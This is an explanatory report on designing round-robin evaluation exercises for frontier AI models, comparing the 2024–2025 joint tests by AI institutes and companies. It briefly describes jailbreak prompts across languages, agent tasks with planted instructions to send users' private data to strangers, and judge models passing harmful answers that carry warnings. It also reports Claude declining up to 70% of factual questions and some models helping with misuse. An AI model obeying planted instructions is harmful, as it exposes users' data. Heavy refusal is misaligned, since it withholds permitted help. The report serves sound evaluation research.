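# Round-robin evaluation exercises for frontier AI models: how to design one among developers, independent evaluators and governments

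## What a round robin is and which questions it can answer

A round robin is an exercise in which several organisations measure the same object and compare their results. Laboratories have made such comparisons for more than a century, according to *Let's call a PT scheme a PT scheme!* (2022), a leaflet from Eurachem, a European network for chemical measurement. Organisations that test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, need similar comparisons.

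Suppose two competent organisations put the same set of science questions to one AI model, and one reports 63% correct while the other reports 71%. A reader cannot tell from the two reports where the gap comes from. The organisations may not have tested quite the same model, since companies that host a model can run it in different configurations. They may have worded the questions differently, or accepted different answers as correct. One of them may have made a mistake. Or the eight-point gap may be normal random variation in the test's results.

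In a round robin, different testers evaluate the same model. In most AI testing, one tester evaluates many models. For instance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that measures models on hidden test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. Such a programme can rank models, but it cannot show whether a second institute would have got the same figures for the same models.

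### A laboratory example

The example below is the measurement of lead in wheat flour. Its steps follow the sequence in *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006).

The organiser mixes a large batch of flour until every portion contains practically the same amount of lead, then measures some portions to check. It also checks that the lead content will stay the same throughout the exercise. It divides the batch into packets, marks each with a code number and sends them out. The laboratories usually know that the packet is a test, although organisers occasionally disguise one as an ordinary customer's sample. Each laboratory measures the lead and reports a figure by a deadline. The organiser decides on a value for the lead content, before or after sending the packets, and keeps it secret until the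 deadline has passed. It then compares the figures with that value, tells each laboratory how it did, and advises those that did badly and ask for help.

The flour has to be well mixed so that every packet contains the same proportion of lead. Otherwise, two perfect laboratories could report different figures, and the organiser would blame the laboratories for a difference in the flour. The organiser keeps the expected answer secret because a chemist who knows it is likely to look for errors only when their result disagrees with it.

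ISO (2023), the international standards body, uses the term "interlaboratory comparison" for this kind of exercise in the final draft of its standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 17043. "Laboratories" there covers any organisation that provides information about items from experimental observation, and the item may be an image or a data set rather than a physical sample. An AI model tested by several evaluators fits this definition. "Round robin" is a looser term. Horwitz (1994), in *Nomenclature of Interlaboratory Analytical Studies*, told chemists to stop using it because people had applied it to studies with quite different aims. The remedy is to keep "round robin" for the exercise in general and give each aim its own name.

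### How an AI evaluation produces a score

Measuring an AI model involves more choices that can vary than most chemical analyses do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, goes through these choices for independent evaluators. The Network is a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

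An evaluation starts from items, which are single questions or tasks. Software called a harness puts each item into a prompt and sends it to the model. The harness also supplies any tools or memory the test allows and retries failed requests. The model normally runs on computers operated by its developer or a hosting company, and the evaluator reaches one dated version of it, called a snapshot, through that company's interface (API).

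The evaluator must also choose settings. "Temperature" controls how random the model's word choice is, and "reasoning effort" controls how long the model works before it answers. More effort generally raises scores and costs more. Evaluators who want to know what a model is capable of adjust prompts, tools and budget until performance stops improving, a process called elicitation. The International Network advises evaluators to do this on different test items from those used for the reported score, and lists failure to do so among the most common and consequential elicitation mistakes.

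The evaluator then scores the answers. A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers, while a second language model often marks open-ended ones against a written scheme. Finally, the evaluator combines the marks into one score, and evaluators with identical transcripts can publish different scores if they use different rules for this step. Suppose the model tries an item four times and succeeds once. Averaging over attempts gives a quarter of a point. Counting an item as solved if any attempt succeeds (the rule known as pass@k, with k attempts) gives a full point, and going by the majority of attempts gives nothing.

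Some of the variation is outside the evaluator's control. Even at temperature zero, where chance should play no part, outputs can differ from run to run, for example because of how a provider batches requests. Two hosts may offer the same model with materially different capabilities because one stores the model's numbers at lower precision or accepts shorter inputs. A host's software may also have a bug. The International Network therefore recommends doing a small trial run, comparing the result with the developer's published score, and investigating if the two are far apart. This check will catch gross faults, but it assumes that the developer's score is sound, which an outside evaluation is partly meant to test.

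### Repeatability, reproducibility, reference value, deviation

Four terms from measurement science make it possible to discuss such gaps precisely. The definitions are slightly simplified from ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023).

Repeatability is the spread of results when one participant repeats a test in the same way. For example, an evaluator might run 200 items on one model snapshot five times and get 61, 63, 62, 60 and 63%. Reproducibility is the spread when different participants run the test. Five evaluators might run those 200 items on that snapshot and get 58, 62, 63, 66 and 71%. The organiser compares each participant's result with a reference value, which here might be the median of the five scores, 63%. A participant's deviation is its result minus the reference value, so the evaluator that reported 71% has a deviation of plus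 eight points.

An eight-point deviation looks serious if the evaluator's repeat runs stay within three points of one another, but means very little if they range over fifteen. According to ISO, a difference within the range of unavoidable random error does not establish a real deviation. A round robin in which everyone runs the test once therefore cannot show whether differences in scores reflect differences between evaluators or only random error.

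Horwitz warns that repeats done together often make a laboratory look more consistent than it is. If the laboratory knows which samples are duplicates, Horwitz prefers repeats done at different times. An AI evaluator that launches five runs in the same hour on the same servers would probably also look more consistent than it is.

ISO defines "reproducibility" on the assumption that all participants use the same method and differ only in staff, premises and equipment. When AI evaluators use their own harnesses, the spread in their results also reflects differences between the harnesses, and the organiser should say so when reporting it.

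The choice of questions is a large source of uncertainty in benchmark scores, and an evaluator who wants to generalise beyond those questions has to allow for it. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report, use a statistical model to split the variance of benchmark scores into its sources and to estimate how hard each question is. In a round robin, all participants face the same questions, so a hard set lowers everyone's score but has much less effect on the differences between them.

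### Three purposes

ISO's *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17043:2023) lists ten purposes that comparisons between laboratories may serve. Three designs matter most for AI models.

Proficiency testing checks how good the participants' everyday results are, so they all receive the same object and each normally uses the method of its own choice. Accreditation bodies, which vouch for the competence of laboratories, rely on this kind of evidence. UKAS (2026), the British one, writes in a draft policy that laboratories must compare their results with those of other laboratories where such comparisons are available and appropriate. A single round is weak evidence against any one participant. Horwitz notes that about one result in twenty will fall more than two standard deviations from the mean by chance alone. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories show their scores to customers,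 which puts pressure on analysts to excel in the test when they should be checking their routine work, and that the organiser can seldom detect this. An AI evaluator would produce the same distortion if it put its best engineers on the round robin and its junior staff on ordinary contracts.

A collaborative study checks a method by having every participant follow the same written protocol exactly, so that only the people, premises and equipment vary. It produces two figures, repeatability and reproducibility, which describe the method and give little information about any participant's skill. Horwitz says meaningful statistics need at least five laboratories, and cites chemistry guidelines that set a minimum of eight. The International Network has ten members, so it could only just reach eight on its own. The *Protocol for the design, conduct and interpretation of collaborative studies* (1988)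 adds that the method should first be optimised in at least one laboratory, to avoid wasting an expensive study on a procedure that hardly anyone has tried.

A key comparison checks whether the measurements of national metrology institutes are equivalent. These institutes maintain their countries' standards for quantities such as mass and voltage. In a key comparison, they measure the same quantity on the same object, but each may use its own apparatus and method. *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), the rules of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), states that the aim is to compare capabilities as each institute realises them, without forcing all of them into the same conditions. Each institute receives a "degree of equivalence", which BIPM's *Guidelines for the evaluation of CMC claims in light of comparison results* (2023) defines as its deviation from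 the comparison's reference value. Key comparisons resemble proficiency tests, but a proficiency test checks whether a participant meets criteria fixed in advance, whereas the organisers of a key comparison presume that the institutes are competent and record how far apart their results are.

Applied to an AI model, the three designs come out as follows.

| Purpose | Held fixed | Left to vary | Likely meaning of a large gap |
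|---|---|---|---|
| Proficiency testing | Snapshot, items | Harness, elicitation, scoring | A participant's way of working has a problem |
| Collaborative study | Snapshot, items, harness, settings, scoring | Staff, computers, accounts | The protocol leaves too much open, or access to the model differed |
| Key comparison | Snapshot, capability to be measured | Each institute's full official procedure | Governments cannot treat the institutes' results as interchangeable |

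The organiser has to pick one of these purposes first. If the protocol prescribes every prompt and setting, close agreement is evidence that the protocol is reproducible, but almost no evidence about whether the participants could have designed a good test on their own. If each participant uses its own harness, the organiser cannot report the spread of results as the reproducibility of a method, because there was no common method. The purpose also affects what is published. ISO makes confidentiality of participants' identities the rule in proficiency testing, while BIPM publishes key comparisons with each institute's name beside its result. Horwitz thinks a single study should usually pursue only one aim, though it may achieve a second as a by-product, for instance when all participants in a proficiency test happen to use the same method.

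ISO requires participants to have established their competence before they join a collaborative study or a key comparison. For AI, it is hard to say what standard they would have to meet, because NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". BIPM calls a comparison in a new field, or one run as training, a pilot study, and does not normally accept its results alone as support for an institute's claims about what it can measure. A first AI round robin would be a pilot study, whichever of the three designs it borrowed.

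### What the participants want from it

Developers, independent evaluators and government institutes would join the exercise for different reasons. A developer already has its own scores but gains from evidence that others can obtain them, partly because the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, as the International Network notes. When an outsider publishes a worse score, the developer would also like to know whether the outsider used the model badly.

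Independent evaluators sell their judgement or ask funders to support it, so they need a way to show that it is good. Chemistry laboratories use their proficiency scores for this. Independent evaluators often have little money for computing, so a design with many repeats will burden them most.

Government institutes want other governments to accept their findings, which is the purpose of key comparisons. They also want to know which outside evaluators they can rely on, which calls for proficiency testing.

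These wishes call for different designs. A developer may well prefer a common protocol built around the settings it recommends for its model. An evaluator whose main strength is elicitation could not demonstrate it under such a protocol, because the rules would forbid it from doing its own elicitation.

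## What the joint tests since 2024 did and found

At least five joint tests of AI models since 2024 resemble a round robin to some degree. The International Network ran three of them. The US and UK institutes ran another on an unreleased OpenAI model, and in the fifth, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. All of these models are now well out of date, so the scores are useful mainly for learning about the testers.

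In most joint exercises, the organisations divided up the work, and only one of them ran any given test. The last column of the table lists the tests that at least two organisations ran on the same model, because only those can show differences between evaluators.

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Tests that two or more organisations ran on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network pilot, October–November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | Two of three benchmarks |
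| Network language exercise, February 2025 | Singapore; Japan and Australia (one language each); UK (cybersecurity) | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Japanese and Mandarin prompts |
| Network agent exercise, July 2025 | Singapore, France, Korea; UK, EU, Australia (cybersecurity) | Names withheld | Cybersecurity baseline; Korean re-runs of one agent |
| US–UK test, December 2024 | US, UK | OpenAI's o1 | None reported |
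| OpenAI–Anthropic exchange, August 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Both companies' public models | None reported |

### The pilot of autumn 2024

The US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download, in the weeks before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they wanted to try out the process of joint testing, so they accepted public benchmarks on which good models already scored close to the maximum. Technical staff met every week, and each team wrote down its settings. Between them, the teams used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect.

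The first benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each problem and had it reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). The US and Singapore institutes used the same eight examples.

| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 |
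| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 |

Singapore's first result was 6.5 points below that of the US. To find out why, the institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to output parsing and token limits, neither of which reflects the model's ability at mathematics. Parsing is the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. If the model writes "the total is $18.00" and the program looks for a bare "18", it may mark a correct answer wrong. A token limit caps the length of a reply, counted in short pieces of text called tokens. If the cap is too low, the reply breaks off before the model reaches its answer. After the correction, Singapore was 0.2 points from the US and the UK was 1.6 points below the US. The Network described the results as aligned.

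The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension. Some of its questions have no answer in the passage, and a model loses marks if it makes one up. Its F1 score combines the share of the model's words that belong in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced. This time the institutes prompted the model differently on purpose.

| Institute | Examples shown | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | SQuAD2.0, F1 (%) |
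|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The US team spent extra time refining its prompt for this benchmark and scored 9.4 points above the UK. Some of that gain may have come from the format of the answers. F1 penalises surplus words, so an instruction to reply with the shortest possible phrase would raise the score even of a model that already understood every passage. The table can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the step-by-step reasoning, because the US changed both at once.

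The Network concluded that "small methodological differences can have a large impact", which is true of both benchmarks. On GSM8K, the institutes meant to do nearly the same thing, and comparing their results exposed a fault that Singapore could fix. The SQuAD2.0 difference didn't come from a fault, but the institutes would have to agree on what they wanted to measure. The UK's 73.3% is a fair measure of how the model does when asked plainly, and the US's 82.7% is closer to what it can do after some elicitation.

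Only the US ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages, so it offers no comparison between institutes.

The pilot is the closest of the five to a real round robin. Three organisations ran the same questions on the same named model, and the Network published each organisation's result under its name. The pilot had no reference value, however, so the tables show how far apart the institutes were but not which was most accurate. It also had fewer participants than Horwitz's minimum of five. The final GSM8K figures are not independent, because the institutes debugged their code together before publishing, whereas a laboratory in a proficiency test cannot revise its figure after seeing everyone else's. The final figures are within two points of each other, but the Network also printed Singapore's original 89.9, which shows that a harness problem had lowered its score by six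 points.

The staff discussed two remedies for next time: registering the method before the test, and agreeing on how to report negative results.

### The language exercise of February 2025

In its next exercise, the Network mostly avoided such gaps by having a single institute run each test. The exercise examined whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English, and whether another model can judge the answers as well as people can. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main strand. Members translated English prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) into nine other languages. Singapore then ran up to 699 prompts per language on Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models with downloadable weights. Both a judge model and human annotators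 at the institute responsible for the language marked each response as acceptable or not. Where the model and the annotators disagreed, the human verdict counted.

On average, people found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The results are reported by language, which doesn't isolate the effect of each institute. Canada annotated the Farsi responses, for example, so an unusual Farsi score might come from the model, the translation or the Canadian annotators. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote. That is reassuring, but up to a fifth of the mismatches may have other causes.

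The same prompt may also test different things in different countries. The Canadian team judged Cantonese responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would respect the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but that copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the request was legal there.

Only a small part of this strand resembled a round robin. Japan and Australia ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts themselves, using Singapore's settings but slightly different hardware and software, to see whether these differences affected the results. This was a good idea, but unfortunately neither the Network's February 2025 summary nor the main findings of the full report gives figures for it. Singapore also ran the English prompts three times and the Japanese prompts twice. It judged the results consistent enough to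 base everything else on a single run, although the report recommends multiple runs for all languages in future.

The comparison between the judge model and the human annotators is better documented. They disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu and 10.6% of Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge model passed the response because of the warning. If each participant in a round robin chose its own judge model, disagreements on this scale would affect the comparison. The scores might shift by less, because a judge that is too lenient on some responses may be too strict on others, and these errors would partly cancel out.

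The UK led a second strand, on cybersecurity, and ran all its tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the UK tested Mistral Large at a temperature of one, with at most 100 messages per attempt and ten attempts per item. The benchmarks were the public Cybench and an internal one from France. Japan and Korea supplied translations, and several members studied the transcripts. The Network concluded that agreeing on prompts and software at the start had saved time compared with the pilot.

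Having one institute run all the tests no doubt saved time, but the pilot's institutes had used that time to find out why they disagreed, which is much of the purpose of a round robin. With only one set of results, a parsing error like Singapore's produces no discrepancy and may go unnoticed.

### The agent exercise of July 2025

The Network's third exercise, its largest, tested agents, which are language models that plan actions, use software tools and respond to the results. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. The US did not take part.

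#### Leakage and fraud

This strand tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests that exposed the agent to a planted instruction, such as one to send the user's private data to a stranger. The rest were harmless requests vague enough that a careless agent could cause trouble. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran the main tests and the other institutes handled translation, annotation and analysis.

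Two of the institutes also ran models. France tried a different model and a different prompt for the judge. Korea ran one of the two agents five times at each of eleven temperatures and found that temperature had no significant effect. Korea used judge models for its scores, while the main pass rates come from people, so differences between the two sets of results can't be attributed to the institutes alone.

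Human annotators passed Model A, the larger agent, on about 33 to 57% of tasks and Model B on about 14 to 35%, depending on the language. Two other models, C and D, acted as judges. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, puts their average disagreement with the human annotators at about 23% for Model C and 28% for Model D. Seah and colleagues report that disagreement ranged across languages from 15 to 36% for Model C and from 23 to 41% for Model D.

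These averages hide errors in opposite directions. Japan's chapter of the report compares a judge with human annotators on one agent's English runs. On malicious requests, the judge passed 66% of runs and the humans passed 49%. On tasks with a planted instruction, the judge passed 26% and the humans passed 66%. An evaluator relying on this judge would therefore have overestimated or underestimated the agent's safety, depending on which type of task was more common in the test.

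Participants may also have calculated disagreement in different ways. The Hindi chapter gives rates for Model D of 44% on fraud and 52% on leakage, and the Mandarin chapter gives 45% and 65%. These rates all exceed 41%, the top of the range in the main text, so averaging them can't produce a figure within that range. The most likely explanation is a difference in the treatment of runs that human annotators marked as impossible to assess. The main calculation excludes these runs, whereas the Mandarin chapter cites them as one reason for its high rates. The same inconsistency will arise in any exercise where participants must report a "discrepancy rate" but the protocol doesn't define the denominator.

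This strand also contains a largely unplanned comparison of human scorers. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's annotations of the English runs. Japan's chapter gives English pass rates based on its own staff's annotations, and Australia's chapter gives English pass rates for the same agents and task groups. The two chapters agree to within four percentage points in eight of ten groups, which is close for such subjective scoring. The largest gap is in Model B's results on 25 harmless tasks, where the pass rate is 12% (three passes) in Australia's chapter and 28% (seven passes) in Japan's.

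The report does not explain this gap, but the Australian team says Model B often stopped midway or failed to complete a tool call on these tasks. Such runs are hard to classify because the agent neither did harm nor finished its job. Since Singapore had produced the transcripts, the gap presumably arose in the scoring. An organiser could copy this arrangement with little effort by sending every participant the same transcripts to score before anyone runs a model.

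#### Cybersecurity

Three network members, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also records the AI Office's part. The three tested two openly released models, which the report calls Model E and Model F, on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string. InterCode has 79 tasks and is much easier. With the standard prompt and a temperature of 1.0, Model E solved an average of 67.5% of InterCode and 10.5% of Cybench, and Model F solved an average of 56.5% and 8.2%.

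The three began with a common baseline to make sure their set-ups were consistent. The baseline used a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and access to two tools, Python and the bash command line. They then divided the variations among themselves, each changing one setting while keeping the rest constant.

That baseline was effectively a small collaborative study, and the spread in the institutes' results would have provided an estimate of reproducibility. Seah and colleagues do not break the baseline results down by institute in the text or tables. The institutes presumably compared their figures, since that was the purpose of the baseline, but readers cannot tell whether the figures agreed to within one point or ten. This breakdown would probably have been the easiest to supply of everything missing from the five joint tests.

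The published findings concern how the test settings affected results. Changing the prompt or removing one of the tools had no significant effect on the success rate in the main statistical analysis. Doubling the token limit to 5 million barely improved performance, and higher temperatures worsened one model's performance.

Small differences mattered a great deal in the pilot, but the two exercises varied different things. In the pilot, each institute wrote its own prompts, and the big gaps came from faults in the code and from one team's work on its prompt. In the cybersecurity strand, the institutes changed one setting at a time inside shared software, and some of the changes were mild. For instance, agents that lost the Python tool ran Python from the command line instead. Harnesses written by different teams probably differ by much more than any single setting in this exercise did, although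 nobody has yet tested that directly on agents.

The report contradicts itself on temperature. In the detailed analysis, Model E got worse as the temperature rose and Model F was unaffected. The list of key findings and the UK institute's summary swap the two models. The detailed analysis is probably right, since two separate analyses in the report support it. Someone might well have noticed the error before publication if the report had used the models' real names instead of letters.

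Model E solved 39 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model F did so on 45. A round-robin participant who tried each task only once would therefore have solved a different set of tasks if they had repeated the test. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts were not much better than five.

Some failures came from faults in the tests rather than from the agents. Seah and colleagues searched the InterCode transcripts for error messages that point to a faulty test environment, such as "Service unavailable", and found them in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, both agents failed all ten attempts, and the example in the report shows an agent unable to download a file that opened normally in a web browser. In another, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" instead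 of "encrypt.py", which alone caused four failures in ten attempts.

The percentages are rough, because a keyword search can show that an error message appeared but not that it caused the failure, and a more capable agent might have worked around the error. Still, they show a weakness of comparisons in which everyone uses the same environment. If that environment is broken, all the participants' scores will be too low but will still agree with one another. The organiser has to check that each task is solvable before the exercise, just as the organiser of the flour comparison tests some packets before sending out the rest.

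### How many members had a result to compare

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the published role of every Network member in all three exercises. It found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. It found no record of two members, Kenya and Canada, running a model in any of the three. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, some about phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents do not show whether members chose these roles or had to accept them.

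Adan and colleagues are concerned with who has authority over evaluations, but their findings also matter for the statistics. In a round robin, a participant is an organisation that submits results, so the pilot and the cybersecurity baseline each had three participants. The language exercise had two for Japanese, two for Mandarin and one for each of the other languages. Readers who count the countries listed on the reports' title pages will overestimate the number of independent measurements.

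The division of labour had advantages. People in Nairobi are better placed than people in Singapore to judge an answer in Kiswahili, and the human annotators caught errors that the judge models had missed. The Network said repeatedly that it was studying methods and that the scores were secondary. The exercises did not set out to measure agreement between institutes, so it would be unfair to criticise them for providing much less evidence about it than the word "joint" suggests.

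### The US–UK test of o1

In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, which describes their work as "separate but complementary tests" of o1 before its release. Both institutes covered cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development, each using its own tasks, and compared o1 with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Their cybersecurity results seem to conflict. The US institute tested o1 on 40 public challenges, and it solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and o1 solved 36% of the ones at "apprentice" level, compared with 46% for the best earlier model.

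Several things could explain the difference. The US challenges may have suited o1, which solved three cryptography problems that no other model solved. The test version of o1 also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Both institutes adjusted their agents to compensate, and one may have done so more successfully. Chance may also have contributed, since ten points on 40 challenges is only four challenges, and the institutes warn that smaller differences may fall within the margin of error. No one can tell from the published figures which explanation is right. If both institutes had run even fifteen or twenty of the same challenges, differences between the task sets would have been much easier to distinguish from differences between the testers.

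This test shared some features of a key comparison. The institutes tested the same model, each used its full procedure, and most results appeared under the institute's name, although the UK withheld its findings on biology. Unlike a key comparison, the test had no common quantity. Percentages of different sets of challenges are not on the same scale, so the difference between them is meaningless.

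Separate tests were arguably the better way to inform OpenAI before a release, because two different sets of tasks cover more than one set run twice, and the institutes had limited time with the model. An organiser who wants to compare evaluators' results has to give up some of that coverage.

### The OpenAI–Anthropic exchange

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and published the results together that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface and compared the results with those of four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

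OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at obeying their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but jailbreaks worked on them more often than on OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

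OpenAI states that it was not aiming for exact comparisons, and its report shows why they would have been hard to make. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude conversations that human testers had selected because particular OpenAI models failed in them. Claude did very well, as expected, since the conversations had not been selected for Claude's failures. In one jailbreaking scenario, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automatic grader. In the tests of factual accuracy, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more and got more wrong. Which is better depends on how heavily the evaluator penalises a wrong answer compared with a refusal.

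The exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI was not a round robin, because the two companies did not report results for the same model on the same test. Their reports show how different models did on each company's tests, but if o3 does well in Anthropic's tests and less well in OpenAI's, the cause could be the tests or the companies running them. Exchanging tests as well as models would fix this. For example, if both companies ran OpenAI's jailbreaking test on o3 and Claude Opus 4, their scores would be directly comparable. A small exchange of this kind looks feasible, since OpenAI says the tests were fairly straightforward to run and that more standardised software would make this easier still.

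There is a good argument for what the companies did instead. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" and that no single team can explore them all. A developer looking for unknown faults in its model therefore gains more from an outsider's tests than from rerunning its own. The exchange also shows that two direct competitors can agree to test each other's models and publish the results, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to recruit developers to a larger exercise.

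No independent evaluator submitted results to any of the five joint tests.

### Developments in 2026

Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published joint test by the Network after the agent exercise. The Network has been writing guidance instead. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Network's July meeting in Seoul, held as it completed its first best-practice document. The members intend to agree on further best practices, particularly for agents. The account does not mention a fourth exercise.

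The guidance should make evaluations easier to compare, but it does not establish that two institutes following it would get the same result. The Network could test this in a collaborative study, now that it has a written procedure to use.

Adan and colleagues make the most relevant recommendation for designing the next exercise. They want every participant in a joint test to have direct access to the model, lead at least one strand, analyse the results as it sees fit and have the right to publish. Their reason is that institutes which only contribute tasks or annotations remain dependent on those that run the models. Separate strands would defeat the purpose of a round robin, but direct access is essential because an institute that never runs the model has no score of its own to compare.

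## Who runs the exercise, who is named and what is published

The organiser has to settle the rules on naming and review, and get every participant to sign them, before anyone has a result. Once the scores are in, participants can see which rules would suit them. The one furthest from the reference value will prefer to have results published under codes, while the one closest to it will prefer names. A developer whose model did badly may ask for another month of review. Each can find a respectable argument for its position, which makes the rules harder to agree on at that stage.

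ISO requires a written plan before a proficiency test starts. The plan includes the statistical method, how much of the results the organiser will publish, and what the organiser will do if it suspects participants of colluding or falsifying figures. Confidentiality has to rest on legally enforceable agreements. In an AI exercise, the supplier of the model has to sign too, because a developer that dislikes how the exercise is going can normally end it by cutting off access.

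Participants might also agree to abandon an embarrassing exercise without reporting it. BIPM makes this difficult for key comparisons. Each comparison goes into a public database before the measurements begin, and the "pilot institute" that runs it has to keep the comparison's status there up to date. The organiser of an AI exercise could achieve much the same by publishing the signed plan, with the number of participants and the expected date of the report.

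### Separating the roles

A round robin involves five roles. In a small exercise it will be tempting to give several of them to one organisation.

| Role | Task | Should not also be |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Writes the rules, collects the results, signs the report | A participant |
| Supplier of the model | Keeps the snapshot available until the last re-run | Holder of the code key; preferably not a participant |
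| Holder of the code key | Knows which participant has which code | Supplier, statistician or participant |
| Statistician | Calculates the reference value and deviations from coded results | A participant |
| Participant | Runs the test and submits a result | Organiser, key holder or statistician |

Under ISO's rules, organisers may take advice from outside experts but may not contract out the design of the exercise, the evaluation of performance or the authorisation of the report. An outside statistician can therefore help with the calculations, but the organiser remains responsible for them.

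National metrology institutes are less strict about separating the organiser from the participants. The pilot institute in a key comparison writes the protocol, collects everyone's results and often measures the object itself. Several rules limit its influence on the outcome. BIPM's *WG-MRA Guidance Document GD-3* allows only one result per participant to count towards the reference value, usually the first, even if the pilot institute has measured the object many times. BIPM's *CCM Guidelines on Final Reports* provides for a coordinating group that can help the pilot institute with the statistics. An AI organiser that insists on taking part could go further by submitting its own result to the holder of the code key before opening anyone else's.

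The most awkward combination of roles is a developer that supplies the shared model and also submits a result. It has probably tested the snapshot for months and knows which settings suit it. If the other participants reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer can see their prompts. It also has a commercial interest in scoring high on programming and low on help with biological weapons. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a similar complaint from Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, about companies that "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

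It is better to include the developer, because its score is the one outside evaluators most want to compare with their own. The developer should submit its result before anyone else gets access to the model, so that it cannot adjust its figure to match theirs. The staff who run its servers should have no contact with its participating team, and the report should label the result as the supplier's own. If the organiser chooses a model with downloadable weights and hosts it independently, the developer cannot see the other participants' work, though it still knows the model better than they do.

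Independent evaluators have ties to developers as well. METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, is funded by donations but receives model access and tokens (prepaid use of the models) from companies it has evaluated, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it cannot mitigate. ISO asks organisers to watch for relationships that threaten their impartiality and to remove or minimise the threat, so ties of this kind would not disqualify an organiser. The same standard seems reasonable for participants, who could declare their ties when they sign up. If participants are identified by codes instead of names, the organiser has to keep those declarations private, because "receives free access from company X" may be enough to identify an evaluator.

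### Candidate organisers

A government institute is well placed to organise the exercise because it can store hazardous material and may already have agreements with developers. But Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that companies may withhold information in future from an institute that passes it on too freely, unless the law compels them to share it. An institute that depends on voluntary sharing therefore has a motive to be lenient with the model's supplier. It would also have to sit out the round or act as both organiser and participant, as a pilot institute does.

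The International Network has the most experience of joint testing, and no single country controls it. But its members are the most likely government participants. It also has no seats for developers or independent evaluators, although UK AISI notes that industry and civil society attended its Seoul meeting. ISO requires an organiser to be a legal entity or a defined part of one, so the Network would probably have to act through one member, as it did when Singapore and the UK led the strands of the agent exercise.

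An association of evaluators would understand what a small organisation can afford to do. One candidate is the AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations. However, an association would be reporting on its own members, and developers might doubt the neutrality of a body that campaigns for them to accept tougher conditions.

A university doesn't sell models or have official findings to defend, but its researchers may depend on developers for access or funding, and few departments can store questions about nerve agents securely.

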